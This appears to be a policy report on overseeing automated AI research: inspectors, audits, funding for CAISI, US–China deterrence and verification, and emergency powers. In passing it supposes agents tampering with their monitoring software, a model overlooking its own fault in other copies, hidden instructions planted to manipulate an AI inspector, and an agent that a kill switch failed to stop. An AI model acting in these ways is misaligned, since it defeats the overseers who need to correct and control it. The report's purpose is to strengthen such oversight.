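Nuclear power offers a close precedent for giving evaluators the same level of access as employees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. They can walk into the control room, follow repairs and read maintenance records without making an appointment.

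The inspectors report problems to the NRC, which can order a plant to shut down, immediately if necessary. The plant also needs a licence to operate. An owner that refuses to cooperate therefore risks losing its business, which is a much stronger incentive than public criticism.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for years while acid slowly ate into the steel lid of its reactor. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, because similar plants had developed cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found a hole in the lid about the size of a football, with only a thin steel lining left to contain the reactor's pressure. The NRC had access, expertise and authority, but its inspector general concluded that a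 wish to spare the owner the cost had strongly influenced the delay.

### Bank supervisors

The largest US banks have permanent teams of government examiners, who can read internal records that shareholders never see. Regulators can order a bank to fix its controls, remove executives or limit its growth. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its risk management. The limit stayed in place until June 2025, and the bank continued to serve its customers throughout.

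This is probably the best precedent for making faster research conditional on safety. A regulator could similarly stop an AI company from adding computing power to automated research until the company's monitoring worked, without interrupting the services it sells.

Bank supervision also shows what happens when regulators act too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Its supervisors had noticed many of its weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. A supervisor used to working over several quarters could be similarly late if an AI system's abilities jumped within a week.

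### Where the comparisons fail

Nuclear and bank regulators can compare measurements with established standards, such as a reactor's maximum pressure or a bank's minimum capital. There is no equivalent standard for how safely an AI company automates its research, so a company ordered to stop could easily challenge the order in court.

An inspector can also get to know a reactor because it stays largely the same for decades, whereas the agents doing the research at an AI company may change several times during an inspector's first year. AI companies don't need anything like a reactor licence or federal deposit insurance to train a model, so Congress would have to create a similar source of leverage, perhaps by requiring a licence for the largest research operations.

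However, AI is easier to supervise in one respect, because a company can usually save the state of a training run, pause it and resume later. A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and closing a bank can frighten depositors elsewhere. Pausing a training run costs money and delays the work, but a mistaken order would do less immediate damage than in nuclear power or banking. It is therefore reasonable to let an AI regulator act on weaker evidence, provided that its first order lasts only a short time.

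### Private audits under public supervision

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, prefers the model of financial auditing. A private firm compares Walmart's accounts, for example, with standards that a private non-profit writes under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without auditors, he points out, Walmart could publish whatever income it liked and investors could not check it. He estimates, with help from an AI coding tool, that audits cost public companies less than 0.10% of revenue on average.

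In early 2026, Ball opposed detailed government safety standards because he doubted officials could design good ones. But he considered the lack of verification in SB 53 and the RAISE Act a serious gap. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first release after SB 53's transparency rules took effect, set off an online argument about OpenAI's safety policy. The law provided no trusted body to settle the dispute. An auditor could have examined the company's records and published a finding.

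Audits of this kind would be quick to introduce, since companies already have written safety policies. But they would only show whether a company followed its own policy, so a company with a vague policy could pass every year. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace a strict one. Accounting had this problem too, and after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors. An AI audit law could go further by having a public body assign the auditor and collect the fee.

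### IFP's plan for a stronger CAISI

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and increase its staff to 184, which comes to about $457,000 per employee for salaries, computing and other costs. IFP treats the $84 million as a minimum because managing a response to automated research would probably take substantially more. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has recommended $50–100 million.

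IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects and internal deployments. CAISI would also organise outside evaluators and sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidise computing power for an alignment team or pay for better monitoring. Using CAISI's analysis, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle biological risks, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency would handle hacking, and the Treasury would handle financial risks.

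This plan would greatly improve the government's expertise. The direct line would also save time, since a company employee's warning wouldn't have to pass through several layers of the Commerce Department. But IFP's list of powers doesn't include forcing a company to admit CAISI's staff or ordering it to stop a project.

Two bills would give the government a legal right to some of the information. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports about an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up AI research. That wording could leave a large gap, because companies mostly tell their agents what to work on and could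 argue that even a very capable research agent had never shown this ability unprompted.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). It is not legally binding, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty. No public audit under the accord is known yet.

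On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in the technology industry. The group's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

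The Force's main task so far is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027. The Force's charter also covers how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and how to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Because of that limit to existing authorities, the Force is unlikely to recommend a new power to halt research. Clayton has already rejected a pause and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

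The Force could act quickly because it reports directly to the president and its members run agencies with substantial powers. But none of the four leaders Trump named comes from the Commerce Department, which IFP wants to lead on frontier AI because CAISI is there. Unless the Force works closely with CAISI, the people with the president's attention may not understand the models.

Clayton compares the task with aviation, where he says the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The history of combining these aims is less encouraging than he suggests. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because critics thought it couldn't both promote nuclear power and regulate it. In 1996, after a fatal airline crash in Florida, Congress also removed promoting aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's main duties. The Force would have the same two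 aims, and its stated purpose puts American leadership first.

### Keeping overseers independent

An overseer can become too sympathetic to the company it oversees without taking any money from it. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR's *Featured Research* page says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR needs the companies' goodwill to do this kind of work, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. It sharply criticised Anthropic's February report and still got deeper access in August, which is some evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced it, though other companies might be less tolerant of criticism.

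CAISI would have a similar problem if it both paid companies for safety work and reported on their failures. It could guard against this by assigning the two jobs to different officials. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, normally to seven years, so that inspectors don't become too close to the staff. AI evaluators might need to move much sooner, although each move would waste some of what they had learned.

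### Finding enough qualified people

Covering the main companies wouldn't take many people. Permanent teams the size of METR's at each of the accord's six signatories would need 15 full-time staff in total, less than a tenth of the number IFP wants at CAISI. Making each team four times as large, to cover security and safeguards as well as the speed of research, would bring the total to 60.

Evaluators who understand how companies train frontier models are hard to find. Most people with that knowledge already work for those companies, often for far more than a government salary. Evaluators who become good at the job are also obvious hires for the companies they inspect. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had inspected would discourage this, but would also make recruiting them harder.

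### Using the company's own AI to check it

Overseers will need AI systems because agents produce far more records than people can read. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Using Claude this way is reasonable for graphing benchmark scores but much riskier for investigating whether Claude itself has misbehaved, because a model with a hidden fault might overlook the same fault in another copy's records. Anthropic could also withdraw the tokens partway through an investigation.

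An overseer could use a rival's model instead, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to agree to send its research secrets to OpenAI's servers. A safer choice is an open-weight model on the overseer's own secure computers, with people checking a random sample of the results. That model would be somewhat weaker than the ones it monitored, and the overseer would have much less computing power than the company. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, puts AI companies' advantage over ordinary users at something like 10,000 times. Public funding for CAISI therefore needs to cover computing power as well as salaries, and the law should let its staff run the necessary tests on the company's chips.

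### Reviews that finish too late

Two of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training during METR's assessment, according to the dates in The Indian Express. Ball's more cautious scenario for automated research, written in February, has noticeably better models arriving every one to two months. At that pace, a model could be replaced twice during an 11-week review.

Permanent evaluators would save time because they wouldn't have to learn how the company works at the start of each review. They could also concentrate on changes since their last check. But a serious warning sign might still take weeks to investigate properly.

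A regulator could have the power to suspend a specific activity while it investigates. For example, if an evaluator found agents tampering with their monitoring software, a senior official could block those agents for seven days from launching large training runs. Customers would keep their service, and staff could continue repairing the software. To extend the suspension, the official would have to give written reasons to an independent judge with the necessary clearance. A false alarm would delay the company's work by a week, but the company couldn't finish the disputed work before anyone had decided whether it was safe.

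## Rivalry and agreements between states

A government can't station evaluators in a foreign AI company unless the company's home government agrees. If it worries about automated research abroad, it has to spy, threaten or negotiate. Negotiation is usually the slowest, so a state that expects AI progress to accelerate suddenly may not want to wait for an agreement.

### Why a small lead could matter more

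IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months. In the central case of Chan and colleagues, AI software doubles in quality every 4.5 months until AI research is fully automated, and ever faster afterwards. If two countries follow this path eight months apart, the leader's software is about 3.4 times as good as the follower's when the leader reaches full automation. Seventeen months later it is about 90 times as good, because the leader has had 17 months of acceleration and the follower only nine. The follower is still eight months behind, but at the pace before automation it would need 29 months to reach the level the leader has at that point.

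The example assumes that both countries have enough chips and that neither copies the other. The gap would also close again if progress reached a ceiling. But the follower can't know in advance whether there is a ceiling or how much damage the leader could do before reaching it. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that this prospect could prompt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action.

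A country with a tenth of the leader's chips would probably lose a race. Stealing the leader's model weights would take fewer resources than racing. If the country wants to threaten the leader, it has to do so early, because threats lose their force once the leader can defend itself against almost anything. A deal also looks best early, while each side still has something to offer. The leader is pulled in two directions as well, since it could hurry through the dangerous period or negotiate while its position is strong. The risk of losing control of AI is a reason for both countries to make a deal, because an AI system that escaped its developers could harm them both.

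### Whether racing without safeguards makes a country safer

Some politicians and companies argue that a country must drop safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it: that technological leads last, that rules slow innovation, and that a faster country is a safer one. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. In his view, a country that gives up safeguards for a few months' advantage soon faces rivals with the same capabilities and has fewer defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control. If all countries reason this way, they all end up less secure.

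His evidence about leads comes from before automation noticeably sped up research, so it is weakest for an intelligence explosion, in which a lead might grow. The evidence on innovation is also indirect, because much of it is about environmental rules. The security argument is stronger, because a large lead is little use to a country that can't control its own AI.

IFP wants the United States to have a longer lead over China and do more safety work. It estimates that export controls, action against distillation and better security could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. Companies could then move some of their chips to safety research without falling behind China. But they would still be competing with each other, so the government would probably have to require them to do this.

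### The argument for deterrence

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that threats of sabotage could restrain every side. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. With the defence by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the argument has five premises:

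1. A state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, could dominate all others and perhaps even neutralise their nuclear weapons.
2. Other states understand this and won't trust a promise of restraint.
3. The likeliest route to superintelligence is fully automated AI research, which rivals can detect in time to respond.
4. Rivals can disable a project through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, missile strikes.
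5. The threat of such attacks discourages states from trying, and clear warnings and inspections can keep the situation stable.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the first premise because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. Whether it could depends on the same unknowns as the intelligence explosion, and on how quickly a country can turn better software into weapons. Chan and colleagues note that experiments and supply chains could hold back even superhuman AI.

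On the second premise, critics doubt that governments have enough foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake. This is a good reason to expect states to prepare attacks, but a president would still have to approve one against a nuclear-armed rival, and might refuse if advisers disagreed about how close that rival was to superintelligence.

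The fourth premise is plausible today. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. However, an attack on a data centre would destroy only the chips, and a company with copies of its weights and code elsewhere could resume its research on other machines.

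Deterrence also conflicts with the case for strong security at AI companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A company might protect its weights from copying while leaving its power supply exposed, but many defences, such as an isolated network, block both theft and sabotage.

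The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues dispute the fifth premise. They argue that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as having its project sabotaged, so it has little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence is still useful if it makes the riskiest methods more expensive, because a state that ignored the threats would have to spend heavily on protection. This is a more modest claim than saying deterrence would prevent superintelligence altogether.

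Critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated research as a red line, and argue that a line can be somewhat vague and still work. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested where that line is. But a country always knows when it is launching a cyberattack, whereas a company that gradually lets AI lead 26%, then 50%, then 90% of its research may not recognise the point at which a foreign government would treat its work as fully automated.

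### Whether a rival could detect it in time

The third premise is probably the weakest. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. He adds that a breakthrough could come too fast for spies to report it, that agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and that the spying could start a crisis.

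Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI development would be dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, and start a sabotage campaign. They might also miss a new model design and do nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this holds for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make automated research easier to observe. They also say that rivals would have plenty of time to disrupt a project, because most projections allow months to years between full automation and superintelligence.

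METR's experience at Anthropic suggests they may be too confident. Even with 11 weeks of inside access, METR could only roughly estimate how much research had sped up, and a foreign agency would usually know far less. In Chan and colleagues' central case, the acceleration is easy to miss in the first year after full automation but reaches tenfold only five months later. A government that needed half a year to notice the change, confirm it and agree on a response could lose most of the time it had to act.

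MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction that states will consider sabotage than as a plan for avoiding war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want to make it more stable through transparency and inspections, which depend on verification methods that are still immature.

### What intelligence agencies could learn

Satellites can photograph a large data centre and measure its heat. Records from the chip supply chain can help intelligence agencies estimate how many chips are inside. Agencies might learn from intercepted messages or a human source that a company has delayed a release or moved its best engineers to a new project. China's leading companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so American analysts can test those models directly.

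None of this would reliably show how much of the research AI is doing. Two identical data centres could use the same electricity while one served customers and the other ran research agents. To learn whether people still chose the experiments and checked the results, a spy would need the company's internal records or a source who understood them. Compartmentalisation would make such a source harder to find. A company or government could also deliberately understate its progress, as Arnold warns.

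Toner and colleagues suggest only that the United States and its allies consider collecting intelligence on foreign companies. IFP has a detailed plan in which the NSA, CIA and FBI would jointly run one organisation focused on Chinese technology, with shared computer systems and leadership. Its targets would include company executives, research leaders, regulators, chip firms and the businesses that maintain laboratories' computers. Analysts would have access to the raw intelligence, hire outside AI specialists, and warn senior officials if Chinese research became an imminent risk or a company broke its commitments. IFP also wants agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track nuclear material.

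Any agreement would require finding undeclared data centres, and the plan would help most with that. It would help less with judging how automated the research is. A rival also couldn't easily tell whether a spy in its laboratory had come to monitor the work or steal it. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American companies have weak security and Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on watching its own citizens.

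### What an agreement would have to count

Suppose two countries agree to spend at most 10% of their AI computing power on making models more capable, and to have a person approve every large experiment. Inspectors would have to answer four questions, each harder than the one before:

1. How many AI chips does each country control, including those it rents abroad?
2. Which chips are training models, and which are running finished ones?
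3. How much of this work improves AI systems?
4. Did a person really approve the large experiments?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of evidence for checking whether countries follow rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so a country trying to cheat would have to defeat several of them. The table combines the paper's main methods with others that IFP discusses.

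| Evidence | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, chip sales records | Location and rough size of large data centres | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, inspections | What a project is for and who approved it | Possible now, but intrusive |
| Power meters | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Simple meters exist, but deliberate disguise might fool them |
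| Devices that monitor network traffic | How data moves between chips and out of the building | Need development and hostile testing |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | Whether a job matches its declaration | Needs secure equipment that both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | Which code or model a chip ran | Limited today; strong versions need better chips |
| AI inspectors | What code and internal records are for | Experimental, and a country could try to trick them |

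How well a power meter can distinguish training an AI model from serving customers depends on whether anyone is trying to cheat. A large training run produces coordinated peaks in electricity use, while serving customers tends to use less power, more evenly. IFP says that telling them apart may be trivial if nobody disguises the work. But a company could add unnecessary calculations to make one look like the other, or tamper with the meter. Sealed enclosures would help against tampering, and disguise would waste some of the company's computing power.

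Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the computing jobs a country declares, much as tax authorities audit a sample of returns. If they re-ran 1% of the jobs, they would have only a 1% chance of selecting a single false declaration, but about a 95% chance of selecting at least one if the country had misdeclared 300. A small sample can therefore deter large-scale cheating, provided that the country declares all of its chips and a repeated job gives a reliably comparable result. Even then, inspectors might not be able to tell from an honest description such as "testing a coding model" whether the results would be used to develop a more capable successor.

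An inspector must read confidential code to judge the purpose of a computing job, and a human inspector could remember trade secrets. IFP describes an AI inspector that would read the records, report only whether the country had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both countries would have to trust this inspector, and the inspected country might hide instructions in its files to manipulate it. Cryptography could in principle prove which model produced an output without revealing anything else, but it currently slows the computation far too much.

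According to IFP, none of the new technologies for verifying agreements is mature. Barely 50 people in the world work on them, by what IFP calls an optimistic count. A reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, so governments that wanted only to control the pace of research might have to stop it.

### Why automated research is easier to hide

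A country would have trouble hiding the chips for a frontier training run or explaining their use. Research agents need far fewer chips and are easier to disguise as customer service agents. Chan and colleagues estimate that 1% of OpenAI's computing power could support about 200,000 research agents. A country could record that much extra use as a week of high demand.

An agreement might allow a data centre to run finished models but not to train new ones. Inspectors might verify this fairly well by measuring power use and network traffic. AI agents running in the data centre could still write training code, study old results and design experiments for another site. The agreement would limit where the country trained its models, but much of the research could continue.

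Negotiators don't yet know how much hidden computing power would be enough to undermine an agreement, because it is unsettled whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back automated AI research. If it would, inspectors could concentrate on the experiments, which are harder to hide. If it wouldn't, a small hidden workforce of AI systems could achieve a lot.

Some rules may be impossible to check. IFP gives the example of a rule that allows training by trial and error only if it aims to make a model safer. The same run might improve both safety and ability, and inspectors can't measure intent. An early agreement would be more dependable if it limited things that leave physical evidence, such as large training runs or the total number of chips at a site, even though these limits would target automated research less precisely.

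### IFP's verification consortium

IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium, or AIVEC. The consortium would decide what might need to be verified under agreements, set deadlines for the technology and fund teams to build it. It would also arrange access to hardware, since a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

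The plan includes a competition in which several teams would each receive a small cluster, using less than a megawatt, and sign mock agreements about what they could run on it. One agreement might ban training, and another might ban a particular model. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The competition would probably expose a device's weaknesses sooner than tests by its own designers, although IFP accepts that no competition can match the skill of a major intelligence service.

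AIVEC would then coordinate a pilot data centre to test whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat its safeguards. Separately, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would build prototypes. Its predecessor did the same in Project Vela to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban.

Foreign governments may not trust equipment that the American government helped to design. IFP acknowledges this but thinks starting quickly is more important. That is reasonable for the early prototypes, but Chinese engineers would need to inspect the designs and try to break them before they are final. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Joint testing would be harder for AI in one respect, because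 a chip useful for verification may also contain technology the United States doesn't want China to have.

### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China about risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the technology AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council said it would be in November.

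It is unclear whether that exchange took place. In a speech that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel and expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also mentioned "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government is known to have proposed a limit on automated research.

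The incident channel could prevent misunderstandings. If American research agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. A prompt message could explain what had happened and help engineers stop the agents. But Arab48 reported in September that the White House had not specified who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover.

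In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government, then agree on when to tell each other. The United States is poorly prepared for this because, according to IFP, no state law would have required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. If a similar attack hit a foreign target, the victim might know about it before Washington did.

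China's government has stressed human control of advanced AI. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in 2024, warns that AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from people. No official Chinese threshold for automated research is publicly known. The clearest statement with prominent Chinese support came from a meeting of scientists in Beijing in 2024, where the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in proposing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The proposal doesn't commit the Chinese government. It would rule out full automation but allow a great deal of supervised research, so it wouldn't necessarily slow progress.

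IFP recommends using the dialogue to draft shared guidelines for managing automated research and discuss which verification methods each side might accept. It notes that American and Chinese companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. These are modest steps, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so it may suspect that any American proposal to slow down is meant to preserve the American lead.

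Other countries would eventually have to take part, because American and Chinese companies both use large data centres abroad. IFP wants the members of an international network of AI institutes to work with China's institute on common verification methods. The network's ten members include Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Countries such as Thailand, which are outside the network but host advanced chips, would also need to let inspectors in.

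## Preparing society and government for rapid change

A country can strengthen its own defences without waiting for an agreement with a rival. IFP argues that better defences would also let AI become more capable before a government had to consider slowing research. But faster AI progress won't speed up every defence equally. An AI system can write a software patch in minutes, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people before it protects anyone.

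### Installing software repairs

Finding and repairing software flaws is digital work, so Chan and colleagues think cyber defence could keep pace with attack. The slowest step is getting thousands of organisations to install each repair. In March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for a serious Windows flaw. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, where many computers still lacked the repair. A hospital has to check that an update won't break its scanners, then find a time to restart them. AI can help with the checking, but some old equipment no longer gets updates.

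IFP's main proposal, Operation Patchlight, is a three-year programme that would give AI security tools and free computing power to the people who defend critical infrastructure. Before 2030, another project would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of widely used code into Rust, a programming language that prevents a common class of memory errors. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate, they would double about seven times during Patchlight. The defenders' tools would improve too, but IFP expected the United States to have four months before Chinese organisations could widely use a model like Mythos, and the programme would take nine times as long.

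IFP wants early help for cloud companies and for firms that run other organisations' computers, because an attacker who breaks into one of them can reach thousands of customers. It also wants internet and financial companies to pool their records to spot attacks spread across many targets, but the systems for doing this don't exist yet.

### Making and giving vaccines

A virus copies itself and spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture, deliver and inject every dose of a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December, and it took until late May 2021 for half of American adults to be fully vaccinated. Using AI to cut the design work to a few minutes would have saved almost none of those 16 months.

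More generally, IFP argues that attackers mostly lack information and practical laboratory know-how, which AI may be able to supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment. It isn't yet clear how much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon. IFP reports that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, but that models have since improved on every biology benchmark. Waiting for clearer evidence would be risky because the defences take a long time to build.

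Some of IFP's measures would make an attack harder. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers and orders, which needs legislation but no new factories. Other measures would give earlier warning. For $80 million a year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could sequence all the genetic material in samples from travellers, waste water and clinics to detect new pathogens that nobody had thought to test for. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) also proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, based on a series of RAND exercises.

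To help the country respond once an outbreak starts, IFP wants Congress to pay for stockpiles and for factories that keep staff and equipment ready between emergencies. It also wants the government to promise to buy antivirals that work against many viruses, and to test ways of cleaning indoor air, such as a type of ultraviolet light. Respirators are probably the best early purchase, since they protect people from an unfamiliar airborne virus on the day it appears. Vaccines take longer even when a factory is ready, because people must still design them, test their safety and give the injections.

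### Supporting people who lose their jobs

Retraining is probably the slowest step in adapting to job losses. Chan and colleagues warn that faster AI progress could displace workers sooner than they can retrain. A student who starts a two-year course might find that the job she is training for has changed before she graduates.

RAND recommends that governments support retraining, but the evidence that it works is mixed. A large randomised evaluation of US federal programmes found that access to funded training did not raise participants' earnings within 30 months. Cash support can help sooner if the government has systems that can deliver it. In March 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computers were too old to calculate payments as a share of each person's former wage. Replacing such systems takes years, but the new ones would be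 useful in any recession.

Governments could also decide in advance when extra help for unemployed workers begins. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes certain levels. A similar rule for larger payments would be simpler than compensating people for jobs lost to AI, because officials wouldn't have to determine why each employer had cut staff. The rule would do little for young people who never got a first job, since they usually don't qualify for unemployment benefits.

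Job losses may also create security problems. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players acted as American policymakers in a scenario where China used propaganda to exploit anger about lost jobs and AI safety, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven of these two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. The players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence and sabotage quickly enough to respond. They also concluded that the propaganda succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, and that state officials might face the trouble first without clear communication with Washington. RAND's designers chose the premise, so the games don't show that such unrest is likely, though they do show which decisions would be difficult.

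### What an emergency plan would contain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but the report says that managing it could take substantial preparation. A sudden gain in capability could call for an emergency response even if the developer still controls the model. For example, evaluators might discover on a Friday evening that a new internal model can break into a realistic copy of a water company's control system, something its predecessor could not do.

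The plan would first need a trigger, such as two independent teams repeating the result. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises without one. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to huge cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional model, FlowGPT. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They could not independently assess the model and depended on what its developer told them. In the scenario, their own government had funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure.

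The plan would also name the person who decides and a deputy. On that Friday evening, one official might have the authority to restrict the model for 48 hours, after which a minister would have to confirm or cancel the order. If only the head of government could act, officials might lose most of a night finding her and explaining the tests.

That official would also need legal powers. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government close data centres in an AI emergency, as Computer Weekly reported. The explanatory statement to the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* calls these "last-resort powers". ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar measures in the House of Lords.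 The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recommended wider powers. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, these would also let the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to a model. The wider powers are more useful, because in the water company example an official could suspend the one model without affecting the data centre's other customers.

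Legal powers are of little use if nobody knows whom to call. The plan should list someone at each AI company who can cut off an agent's access at any hour, and someone at each data centre who can disconnect a cluster. It should cover several operators because a system may run in more than one place, so closing one building might not stop it. Staff should test these arrangements regularly. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after its "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

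Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately rehearsing disasters in which AI damages banks, telecommunications or power and water supplies. They are also planning how to brief Congress afterwards. OpenAI says it holds such exercises but doesn't consider the scenarios inevitable. Companies and governments would learn more by rehearsing together, because separate exercises can't show whether a company's staff would obey an official they had never met.

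Some legislators have also taken part in an exercise, which CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes. Members of two House committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played the Chinese government.

### When to shut systems down and when to restart them

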